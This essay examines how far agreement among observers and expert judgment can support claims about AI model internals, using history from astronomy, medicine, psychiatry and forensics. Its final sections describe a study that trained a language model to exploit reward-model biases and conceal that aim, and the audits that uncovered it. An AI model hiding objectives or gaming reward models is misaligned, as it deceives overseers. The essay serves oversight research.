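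A mechanical procedure can still be useful. A developer that must use settings published by others can't adjust them after seeing an awkward feature, and an auditor with access to the model can rerun the analysis and compare the results line by line. If the method has a flaw, researchers can find it once and correct it for everyone, as Bennett and colleagues did for brain scans. These safeguards make it harder for a developer to slant its report, deliberately or not, but they offer little protection if the autoencoder never learned the relevant feature.

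Even the safeguards depend on outsiders being able to inspect the procedure. Galison recalls that just after the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the interactions of elementary particles. Physicists were thrilled until the companies told them its composition was a trade secret, so they could never be completely confident that they understood what they were studying. A regulator would be in a similar position if a developer ran a strict but private pipeline on its own model and shared only the result.

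## Objectivity as agreement between observers

A regulator who can't inspect a developer's pipeline could instead give the model to a second team, let that team work however it likes, and see whether it reaches the same result. Even competent observers may not reach such intersubjective agreement. In astronomy and medicine, they turned out to disagree a good deal when somebody checked.

### Astronomers, radiologists and pathologists

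In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant at Greenwich whose star timings kept differing from his own, which he assumed were right. Two decades later the astronomer Friedrich Bessel compared his timings with those of an assistant in Königsberg and found that his own were ahead by more than a second, although nobody thought either man careless. *Astronomers Mark Time* (Schaffer, 1988) explains that astronomers after Bessel called such differences between observers in the same situation the "personal equation", and that the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt later modelled his reaction-time experiments on them.

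In 1883, Australian observatories set out to measure their longitudes more accurately. They sent the scientist Pietro Baracchi to each one to compare his timings with those of its main observer. According to Museums Victoria, his timings typically differed from theirs by no more than a quarter to a third of a second. At Melbourne's latitude, the Earth's surface moves about 120 metres in a third of a second, so the astronomers had to correct for these differences.

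The correction made the observers agree without showing which of them was right. This was enough for calculating longitude, because the difference in longitude between two observatories depends on the difference between their timings, and an error that both observers make cancels out. But the correction could not establish exactly when the star crossed the wire.

Medical researchers had a similar surprise in the 1940s. The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and a group of chest specialists compared four kinds of X-ray film to find the best one for detecting tuberculosis in mass screening. Five readers separately examined the films of more than 1,200 people, and they disagreed so much that the choice of film hardly mattered. The radiologist Henry Garland brought this result and the studies that followed to his profession's attention. A reader working alone typically missed about three in ten of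 the films that showed signs of disease, and readers often contradicted themselves when they reread the same films.

One remedy was to have two people read every film. If each misses 30% of the diseased films and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a faint shadow behind a rib is hard for everyone to see.

In Britain, Charles Fletcher and Peter Oldham found that doctors graded coal miners' lung disease from X-rays more consistently when they had a set of standard films beside them. The International Labour Office later published such films with rules for reading them. A reader picks the standard film closest to the miner's and also records the neighbouring grade if they seriously considered it. The films and rules gave readers in different countries a shared meaning for words like "moderate". They could not help a reader notice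 a shadow, or show that coal dust rather than smoking or age had caused it.

In 2015, a team led by the physician Joann Elmore published a test in which 115 American pathologists each read slides from 60 breast biopsies. A panel of three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case.

| Reference diagnosis | Readings that matched it |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
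| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| Harmless, without atypia | 87% |

The overall figure of 75% describes none of these groups well. The pathologists agreed about obvious cancers and disagreed about borderline cases, where a patient most needs a second opinion. The three specialists had been unanimous on only 75% of cases before discussing them. In practice a pathologist can ask for more slides or consult a colleague, so the test probably makes hospital diagnosis look somewhat worse than it is. A developer who reports that two teams agreed on 95% of a model's features should still have to report how often they agreed on the features that were hard to classify.

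### How psychiatrists came to agree

Psychiatrists had a harder problem because they seldom had a slide or a later autopsy to settle an argument. Around 1970, researchers showed recordings of the same interviews to psychiatrists in the United States and Britain. For one patient, 69% of the Americans and 2% of the British diagnosed schizophrenia. Almost all the British psychiatrists agreed that this patient did not have it, so a London hospital could have collected a dozen second opinions without discovering the disagreement.

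The American Psychiatric Association tried to reduce such disagreements in 1980 with the third edition of its diagnostic manual, which replaced loose descriptions with lists of symptoms and rules for counting them. In the current edition, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks. Psychiatrists who follow a rule like this, particularly with a scripted interview, agree more often than those who rely on their general impression.

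But two patients can both satisfy the rule with only one symptom in common, so satisfying it does not show that they have the same illness. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, described reliability as the manual's strength and lack of validity as its weakness. Until 1973 the manual listed homosexuality as a disorder. Psychiatrists could probably have agreed closely on which patients it covered, but their agreement would not have made homosexuality an illness.

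The same could easily happen with a label such as "deception". Suppose a laboratory decides that a feature is deceptive if at least three of the ten texts that activate it most strongly contain a lie. Its researchers will agree more than before, but they will all leave out a feature that responds when the model conceals something without saying anything false.

### Correcting for chance

Two people can agree a lot of the time by luck, especially if they both give the same answer to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which Mahale used to compare circuits, corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the formula in 1960:

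κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each assigned categories at random, using each category as often as that rater actually did.

Suppose two researchers each sort 100 features into harmless and harmful:

| | B says harmless | B says harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says harmless | 85 | 5 | 90 |
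| A says harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two observers agree on 90 of the 100 features, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each calls 90% of features harmless and 10% harmful, so by chance they would both say harmless 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say harmful 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Their expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which means they achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

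The table also shows that the researchers called 15 features harmful between them but agreed on only five of those. For an auditor looking for harmful features, the 90% agreement figure makes their judgments look far more reliable than they are.

Kappa has its own drawback because it depends on how common each category is. If the same two researchers had agreed on 45 harmless and 45 harmful features and again split evenly on the other ten, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from studies with different mixtures of cases is therefore risky. Psychiatrists do compare them across diagnoses, with that caution. In trials of the fifth edition of their diagnostic manual, clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients reached a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression.

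The assumed chance level can also be wrong. In a task common in interpretability research, participants see some images that strongly activate a feature of a vision model and some that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it. Someone who guesses should be right half the time. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry little information about the feature. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could use the barely activating images to work out what the feature was not about and choose the other image. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 as more interpretable, by 83% to 80%. Measured from these higher baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher, by 27 points to 23.

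Kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can treat a gap of three points on a scale as worse than a gap of one:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. If ratings of the same item differ as much as ratings from the whole pool, the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. If they differ more, alpha is negative. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

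### Agreement about interpretability findings

Few researchers have measured whether people agree about features, and those who have were asking quite different things.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether people can grasp a sparse autoencoder's features without a written label. They showed an observer five short texts, four that activated a feature and one "intruder" that did not. The observer had to pick the intruder, and each feature's score was the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 20%. Paulo and Belrose acted as the human observers themselves and averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model. On 40 features, the two human observers' scores correlated at 0.87.

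This figure is high, but it comes from three to five attempts per feature by people who had designed the test together. It is also a correlation, so it ignores constant differences between their scores. If one person had scored exactly 20 points lower than the other on every feature, the correlation would still have been perfect.

More importantly, the two people agreed about how easy each feature was to recognise, but might have had different ideas of what it meant. One might think a feature responds to legal language and the other that it responds to Latin words, and both might still find the same intruder in a set of court rulings. Every attempt at the test has a right answer, because the network's activity shows which text is the intruder, so Paulo and Belrose didn't have to rely on agreement to know that the observers had noticed something real.

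In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) had no such answer to compare with. They built a chat system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which ones respond to dogs. They tried it on a network that generates faces and on a small one that sorts pictures into ten classes. For each network, nine evaluators rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness.

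| | Face network | Picture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Identical ratings | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Ratings within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |

Chouman's group describes the third row as strong agreement, but the ratings agree no better than if evaluators had chosen at random among 3, 4 and 5. Evaluators who did that without reading the explanations would give an average rating of 4.0. Any two of them would give identical ratings a third of the time and come within one point of each other 77.8% of the time.

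Chouman and colleagues attribute the low alphas to differences in standards, since experts gave the face network's explanations an average rating of 3.76 and beginners gave them 4.17. Such a difference would be a personal equation, which one could correct for by subtracting each evaluator's average rating and recalculating alpha. They don't report doing this, and the 0.4-point gap between the groups is probably too small to explain an alpha of almost zero.

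The explanations may all have been about equally good. Alpha would then be low even if the evaluators were careful, because there would be no real differences for them to detect. In either case, the ratings may show that people were fairly satisfied with the system, but they can't show which of its explanations to trust.

Colin and colleagues came closer to testing the words that people attach to features. Their participants looked at images that activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. The researchers then used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Median similarity ranged from 0.433 to 0.519 across six vision models, on a scale where 1 means that the language model represents two descriptions as vectors pointing in the same direction. The researchers reported no chance level, so it is hard to say how much agreement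 0.5 shows.

They separately measured whether each description matched the parts of the images that activated the feature, since people can agree on a description that is wrong. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to both agreement and accuracy. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest agreement of the six models and the second-lowest match between descriptions and images.

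Joshi and colleagues studied agreement about the claims in research papers rather than about features. They asked seven language models to place each of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on their three-rung causal ladder twice, once according to what the method could establish and once according to the claim's wording. A claim counted as a possible overstatement if its wording was placed on a higher rung than its method.

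The models reached an alpha of 0.66 on the method and 0.56 on the wording. Joshi's group had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement, so only the judgments about method passed. All seven models agreed about the method for 70% of claims, but about the wording for only 34%. One model found possible overstatement in 34% of claims and another in 66%, so a reader could conclude that interpretability papers are mostly careful or mostly not, depending on which model judged them. The models hardly agreed on their own confidence, with an alpha of 0.11.

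Some of the agreement came from the instructions. Every model received the same codebook and worked examples, and the codebook put the word "encodes" on the top rung, where a claim needs the strongest evidence. A checklist for researchers at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim on the lowest rung. If all seven models had followed the checklist perfectly instead of the codebook, they would have agreed just as well about this word, but on the opposite answer.

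Averaging these results would not give a meaningful figure for how far observers agree about interpretability. A correlation of 0.87, a 78% rate of near misses and an alpha of 0.66 are on different scales; the chat system's ratings alone produced both 78% and 0.02. The observers also judged different things: how easy a feature is to recognise, how good an explanation seems, and how strongly a paper words its claims. None of these studies tested whether two teams given the same model would pick out the same features as signs of deception. A developer who cites agreement as evidence for a safety claim would need that experiment, or something close to it.

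### Language models as observers

Seven people would have taken weeks to classify 186 claims. The slowest language model took about an hour and a half, and running all the models cost about $139. At that price, a developer can easily run a hundred AI observers and might mistake their agreement for a hundred separate opinions.

Joshi and colleagues treat agreement between their seven models as a check on consistency and warn against taking it as evidence that the answers are right. The models came from six companies, but all had learned from text that includes the interpretability literature, so they may have picked up the same habits of reading it. The pattern of agreement supports this caution, since the two models that agreed most closely on both the method and the wording were the two made by the same company, Anthropic.

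It is possible to calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of extra observers. Suppose n raters each estimate some quantity, such as how harmful a feature is from 0 to 10. Each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

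If m raters made entirely unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent raters that would do as well as the n real ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Seven raters whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent raters (m = 7/5.8), so the six models after the first add only about 0.2. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Two raters whose errors correlate at only 0.2 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent raters, which is better than any number of raters at 0.8.

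In this formula, r is the correlation between the raters' errors, which is harder to measure than the correlation between their ratings. Two excellent raters will give very similar ratings because both are right. Researchers need cases with known answers to distinguish shared mistakes from shared accuracy.

Figures from Paulo and Belrose allow a rough guess at how much error language models share. On the intruder test, the scores of two models, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B, correlated with a person's scores at 0.77 and 0.78. If the person's scores were the truth and the models' errors were unrelated, the models' scores should have correlated with each other at about 0.77 × 0.78, or 0.60, but they correlated at 0.89. After removing the part of each model's scores that the person's scores predict, the remainders correlate at about 0.72. If that correlation were all due to shared error, seven such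 models would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

The extra agreement between the models probably isn't all error. The person saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and each model saw 100, so the models may have noticed real differences that didn't show up in the person's noisier scores. But the calculation shows how two models can agree with each other much better than either agrees with a human, and why a developer shouldn't present the higher figure as conclusive.

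AI judges can also all be wrong in the same direction. When Chouman's group asked two language models to rate the chat system's explanations, both rated them higher than the human evaluators did. For explanations of the face network, the average rating was 4.60 from Claude Opus and 4.25 from GPT-5.1, compared with 4.01 from people. Averaging the two models' ratings would still have produced an inflated score.

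The same model can give different judgments when its instructions change. Claude Opus 4.5 found possible overstatement in 53.5% of the research claims when it worked interactively with tools and human supervision, and in 41.9% when it received one fixed prompt per claim. A panel should therefore vary its prompts and working methods as well as its models.

People share errors, and the formula also applies to them. Pathologists trained at the same hospital, for example, may all overlook the same thing. AI observers differ in practice because a developer can create a thousand nearly identical ones in an afternoon. Their agreement looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know how similar they are.

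### When agreement should carry weight

The philosopher of science Helen Longino gave the best-known account of when a community's agreement deserves respect. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. Researchers who find that a hormone and a behaviour occur together will count this as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones regulate behaviour and don't merely accompany it. The data do not supply that assumption, and the people who rely on it often don't notice they are making it.

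Interpretability has assumptions of this kind. When researchers judge a feature by its label, they assume that the meaning of any understandable feature can be stated in a few words. Paulo and Belrose reject this assumption, so they designed a test that does not use labels. Two teams that share the assumption will not discover it by comparing their labels.

Longino therefore judges a community by how well it exposes its members' assumptions to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that a method of inquiry is "objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what people believe. She proposes four conditions:

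1. There are recognised places to publish or present criticism.
2. People respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds.
3. The community has public standards that critics can appeal to, and that are themselves open to criticism.
4. Intellectual authority is roughly equal, so that nobody wins an argument merely through position. Longino calls this "tempered" equality because it still leaves room for differences in competence.

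Published interpretability research meets these conditions reasonably well. Later researchers described one of GPT-2 Small's "Negative Name Mover" heads better, and the field adopted their description. Joshi's group published its codebook, so anyone can see that the codebook treats the word "encodes" differently from the checklist. A developer's private analysis of its own model does much worse. Suppose ten of its employees agree that a feature is harmless. If they had nowhere to object in public, no written standard to cite, and a manager who wanted to release the model, their agreement carries little more weight than one employee's opinion.

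Longino argues that a community that meets all four conditions will catch the peculiar ideas of individual members but not an assumption they all share, and people may trust that assumption more because it has survived criticism. She distinguishes narrow justification, where a claim has withstood criticism from within the community, from broad justification, where it has also withstood criticism from outside. The London psychiatrists had narrow justification for their way of diagnosing schizophrenia, but they needed colleagues from New York to show them that it was one of several.

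An obvious objection is that outsiders can't check claims about the inside of a neural network. Anybody can read a model's response to a request in a behavioural test and form an opinion about whether it was dangerous, but few people can assess a diagram of attention heads. Most of those who can learned the subject from the same papers as the people who drew the diagram. This would be a problem even if developers were perfectly honest, because people who use sophisticated methods can easily overestimate how much they understand.

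The objection has some force, but not everyone outside the field is a layperson. The dead salmon study came from brain imaging, and interpretability researchers learned a good deal from it. A statistician who has never seen an attention head can still ask for a kappa statistic, notice that two raters agreed on only five of fifteen harmful features, or suspect that the observers saw each other's answers. A radiologist would know to ask about the borderline cases. These people don't share the field's assumptions but are competent to judge its evidence, provided that the developer gives them enough access.

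These checks would not enable a statistician to determine whether "deception" is the right word for a feature, and giving more people a vote would not necessarily produce a better answer. Critics of Longino's approach have asked whether non-scientists should have as much authority as trained scientists, and who should have an equal say. Longino concedes that competence counts by calling this equality "tempered", but somebody still has to decide who is competent to name a feature.

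## Objectivity as trained expert judgment

People usually decide who is competent by asking who has been trained. People who read brain waves and X-rays have long claimed that their trained judgment goes beyond any written rule. A developer could make the same claim for researchers who, after looking at thousands of features, say that none represents deception. Whether to believe these researchers depends on how they could have acquired the skill and whether anyone has tested it.

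### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expert intuition from different directions. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly it can fail, while Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions worked remarkably well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a situation reminds the expert of what followed in similar ones. This can work only if the environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and if the expert has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

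Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

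Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. While in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed his assessments were nearly worthless, but he kept feeling that he had insight. Skill at one task also may not extend to another. For example, financial auditors who are good at checking unpaid bills may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

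Interpretability researchers work in a very regular environment, since the same weights and input give the same activations. Some tasks also give them excellent feedback. A researcher who predicts that switching off an attention head will lower the model's score for "Mary" can check within seconds, and people who do this for a few years probably get good at it. Feedback is worse when they name a part. The researchers who called head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small a "Negative Name Mover" got no signal that a broader description would fit better until another team studied the head on ordinary text. A researcher who dismisses a feature as "role-play" may never learn that it was the one that mattered.

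Interpretability researchers are therefore probably skilled at predicting the results of experiments, but their skill at identifying what a model's parts are for is unknown. A claim that a model has no mechanism for deception depends heavily on identifying what its parts are for. Researchers' experience may also go out of date, because what they learn about one model only partly applies to the next.

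Kahneman and Klein don't require anyone to measure an expert's accuracy. Researchers in Klein's field often identify experts by asking their colleagues, which makes sense for fire captains because their colleagues can see how far the fire spread. When neither the experts nor their colleagues can see the outcome, the only way to find out how accurate the experts are is to test them on cases with known answers. Nobody properly tested fingerprint examiners this way until they had been working for about a century.

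### What fingerprint examiners knew from experience

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark a finger leaves at a crime scene, with clean prints taken from a known person. The examiner picks out details in one print, such as where a ridge ends or forks, looks for them in the other, and judges whether enough correspond. Some examiners want eight or twelve matching details, and others use no fixed number.

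In 1984 the US Department of Justice called fingerprint identification "infallible". A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit later testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in that many identifications. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised Barack Obama, published the fullest criticism of such claims in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It objected that the witness had assumed that every mistake had come to light. An examiner rarely learns the right answer in a real case, and a wrong match may help convict the suspect, which then seems to confirm the match.

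One such mistake came to light after the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid. An FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, and it was wrong. The examiner had first marked seven details in the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print after seeing it.

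The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues used this case in an experiment published in 2006. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that it was the pair the FBI had got wrong, but told them to ignore this. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The prints had not changed, so either the story or the passage of time had changed the examiners' conclusions. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

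A later study makes time alone an unlikely explanation. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months, without giving them a misleading story. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

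### Error rates on prints of known origin

Those 72 examiners had taken part in the first large study designed to measure accuracy, published in 2011 by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, some of them FBI scientists. The researchers assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the second group hard, they searched a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. Each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs and could answer "match", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". The examiners gave 3,628 definite answers about prints from different fingers, and six were wrong matches. They missed true matches much more often, about 7.5% of the time.

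*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) reports far more wrong matches. Its pairs of prints from different fingers should have been easier to tell apart, because the researchers hadn't searched a large database for lookalikes.

| Study | Wrong matches among definite answers | Rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 1 in 306 |
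| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1 in 73 |

The last column gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the results. PCAST wanted juries to hear this figure because a small study can produce a perfect score by luck. An examiner with a true error rate of 26% would still get ten tests in a row right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on ten tests can't rule out a rate that high.

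The Miami-Dade researchers thought that 35 of the 42 wrong matches in their study were probably clerical errors. PCAST refused to exclude these, because researchers who drop errors after seeing the results can make any method look good. Counting them is the right policy for defendants, since a clerical error can also help convict someone. But the lower error rate, which leaves them out, is probably a better guide to what a trained examiner can do.

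Both figures are far from one in 11 million. PCAST still concluded that fingerprint comparison works, but that juries must be told how often it fails. It concluded that bite-mark comparison, in which dentists try to match marks on skin to a suspect's teeth, does not work. In one study, when the biter's teeth were not among the options, certified examiners wrongly matched the marks to someone else 17% of the time. In an Australian study of six marks, dentists with more than twenty years' experience tended to disagree most about whether human teeth had made each mark.

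Bite-mark examiners, like fingerprint examiners, had a professional board, certification and long experience, so an outsider could not have told from credentials alone which group was reliable. Interpretability's conferences, published methods and respected senior researchers likewise do not show whether its researchers can recognise deception.

### A proven method and its use in one case

PCAST divides the question of whether to believe an examiner into two. A method has "foundational validity" if studies with known answers measure its error rate and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. Because no one can inspect an examiner's reasoning, researchers treat it as a black box, giving many examiners many realistic samples and counting the mistakes. "Validity as applied" means that this examiner used the method properly on this evidence. Good studies of the method don't establish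 that, because the examiner may be worse than average or the fingerprint may be more smudged than any in the studies.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a 2022 study, shows why the second question matters. In it, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. They wrongly declared a match less than 1% of the time. About four in five examiners made no errors, and a small number made most of the mistakes. The average error rate therefore overstates how often most of these examiners err and greatly understates it for a few, so a court needs to know how the examiner in front of it performs.

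In a follow-up study by FBI scientists, examiners who declared a match had changed the details they marked on the latent print in more than 90% of cases after seeing the known print, usually by adding some. PCAST therefore wanted every laboratory to make examiners write down what they see in the latent print before looking at the suspect's. Ideally, laboratories would also slip unannounced test cases into ordinary work, as US airport security does with weapons in luggage, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

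Both questions apply to a developer's report. Even if researchers have shown that a method finds deceptive features in test networks, the developer's team may have used it carelessly or on a model unlike those networks. The team probably also knows that the model passed its behavioural tests and that colleagues want to release it. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) points out that forensic examiners are badly placed to weigh the other evidence in a case because they hear about it from police and prosecutors. An interpretability team that hears about the rest of the safety case from the developer is in much the same position.

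### How forensic scientists replied

Two fingers can leave smudges that look alike, even if each finger's ridges are unique. Some defenders of fingerprint evidence start from that uniqueness. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that comparison rests on the premise that the ridges on a person's skin form a unique and lasting arrangement, which may well be true. Similarly, interpretability researchers can misread a model's weights even though every model has definite weights.

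The department also argued that the Miami-Dade rate was unlikely to apply to the FBI, because a second examiner there would have caught many of the errors. It suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, but PCAST answered that both examiners may make the same mistake on a misleading pair of prints. The FBI study still gives the department's argument some support. Five of its six wrong matches occurred on pairs that most other examiners had correctly excluded, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught most of them. Nobody had measured how much such checking helps in practice.

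Firearms examiners had a weaker reply, because it was circular. Their professional association says that two marks have a common origin when they are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that it is a practical impossibility for another tool to have made the mark. When PCAST asked how an examiner recognises a practical impossibility, the FBI Laboratory answered that it is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement. An interpretability researcher comes close to the same circular reasoning by saying that a feature stands for deception because it clearly responds to deceptive text.

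Other forensic scientists worried that studying examiners' biases would distract from building methods that need less judgment. PCAST agreed that automated comparison was the more important long-term goal, but courts were using human examiners in the meantime. In 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal, which denied that comparing patterns is a kind of measurement and that only one type of study can validate it. The second objection is reasonable, but any substitute for that type of study still has to show roughly how often examiners are wrong, which decades of casework had not done.

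### Testing experts on attention heads and features

Interpretability researchers have few tests of this kind, and the existing ones mostly lack an answer key.

Haklay and colleagues tested an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, that ran its own experiments to work out what each part of six published circuits does. They marked its answers against the experts' published descriptions, but in several cases they began to doubt the descriptions instead. One description, of the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, fitted only 42% of the passages they checked.

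The experts labeled the head while studying how the model completes names, but the check used general text, so the label may fit that task and fail elsewhere. The figure therefore doesn't quite prove the experts wrong, but it does show that trained people can share a label without anyone having stated where it applies.

Experts did better when their judgments could be checked against the network itself. Haklay and colleagues reasoned that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads, and scored groups of heads from −1 to 1 by how much closer their members were to one another than to heads in other groups. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. So trained researchers had noticed something real about which heads belong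 together, although the scores are low enough to leave much about the groups open to disagreement. The test did not check whether the experts gave the groups the right names.

Experts also have to work with descriptions that machines have already written. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system for finding bad automatic labels and tried it with three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience. Three language models had each described all 16,384 features taken from Google's Gemma 2 9B model. For each feature, the system showed the phrases the models agreed on next to texts that activate the feature. The researchers had to say whether the descriptions fitted and, if not, what had gone wrong.

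One of the three researchers read the machines' phrases before looking at the texts. For a feature the machines had summarised as "missing", this researcher searched the texts for that idea, found few examples and marked the description as inadequate. The researcher later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", changed the verdict to well explained, and reversed two other verdicts in the same way. The two researchers who first formed their own guess from the texts made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues call the effect anchoring, meaning that a first suggestion pulls later judgments towards it.

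This evidence is weak because it comes from one person and three features. The machines' phrase may even have helped, since an omitted citation is arguably something missing. The features had no known answers, so nobody can say whether the first or the second verdict was right. The study's reference labels came from one of its authors, who consulted a language model's reasons before deciding. Kim and colleagues don't present these labels as ground truth. They recommend looking at the evidence before the machines' summary, which is nearly the rule the FBI adopted after Madrid.

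The study also gives some reason to keep people involved. Fixed score thresholds caught only 10% of the features that the reference labels classed as noise, and rated most of the noise features they missed as "well explained". The researchers' sessions, in which a program extended their labels to features they hadn't inspected, caught between 67% and 87%. But the three researchers agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66, and differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature noise. A developer could therefore make its features look better by hiring lenient labelers.

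### A blind audit for a hidden objective

Researchers can create a known answer to check findings against by training it into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have an aim it would not admit to. They then asked teams who didn't know the aim to find it.

The aim involved reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A model that learns to please its reward model may pick up the reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models like recipes to contain chocolate even when it doesn't belong. They planted the aim in stages:

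1. They trained the model on made-up documents that described the 52 mistakes as real research findings.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes in its answers and left out the other five.
3. They trained it not to reveal this aim when users asked about it.

The model then began to exploit the five remaining mistakes too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Learning 47 separate bad habits would not explain the other five. The result suggests that the model had learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, so the researchers could reasonably treat that aim as the right answer.

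Four teams investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the aim. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not identify the aim.

This is much better evidence of skill than a panel's agreement or its members' years of experience, because the organisers would have known if the teams were wrong. But the test was small. If we treat the three successes as independent trials and apply PCAST's calculation, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%. The trials weren't fully independent, since every team studied the same model.

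The result also does not show that teams succeeded because they looked inside the model. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the other team had neither. The training data included documents that explained the mistakes in plain English. A sparse autoencoder can help a team find such documents, because researchers can look up which texts most strongly activate a suspicious feature, but an ordinary text search can find them too. An auditor who works for a regulator may not get the training data, and the data might not contain such documents.

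The researchers also compared eight auditing techniques in an unblinded follow-up. One of the more surprising techniques needed no access to the weights. Chat models normally write only the assistant's side of a conversation, but the researchers had this model write the user's side. The resulting text revealed information about the model's aim that was missing from its replies as the assistant, apparently because the training in secrecy had covered only the assistant role.

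### Later contests and AI auditors

Four months later, Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to an AI agent. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the aim in 13% of single investigations under realistic conditions. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. The AI auditor was then clearly worse than the human teams with full access, but a developer can repeat its investigations cheaply and measure its success rate far more precisely than a human team's.

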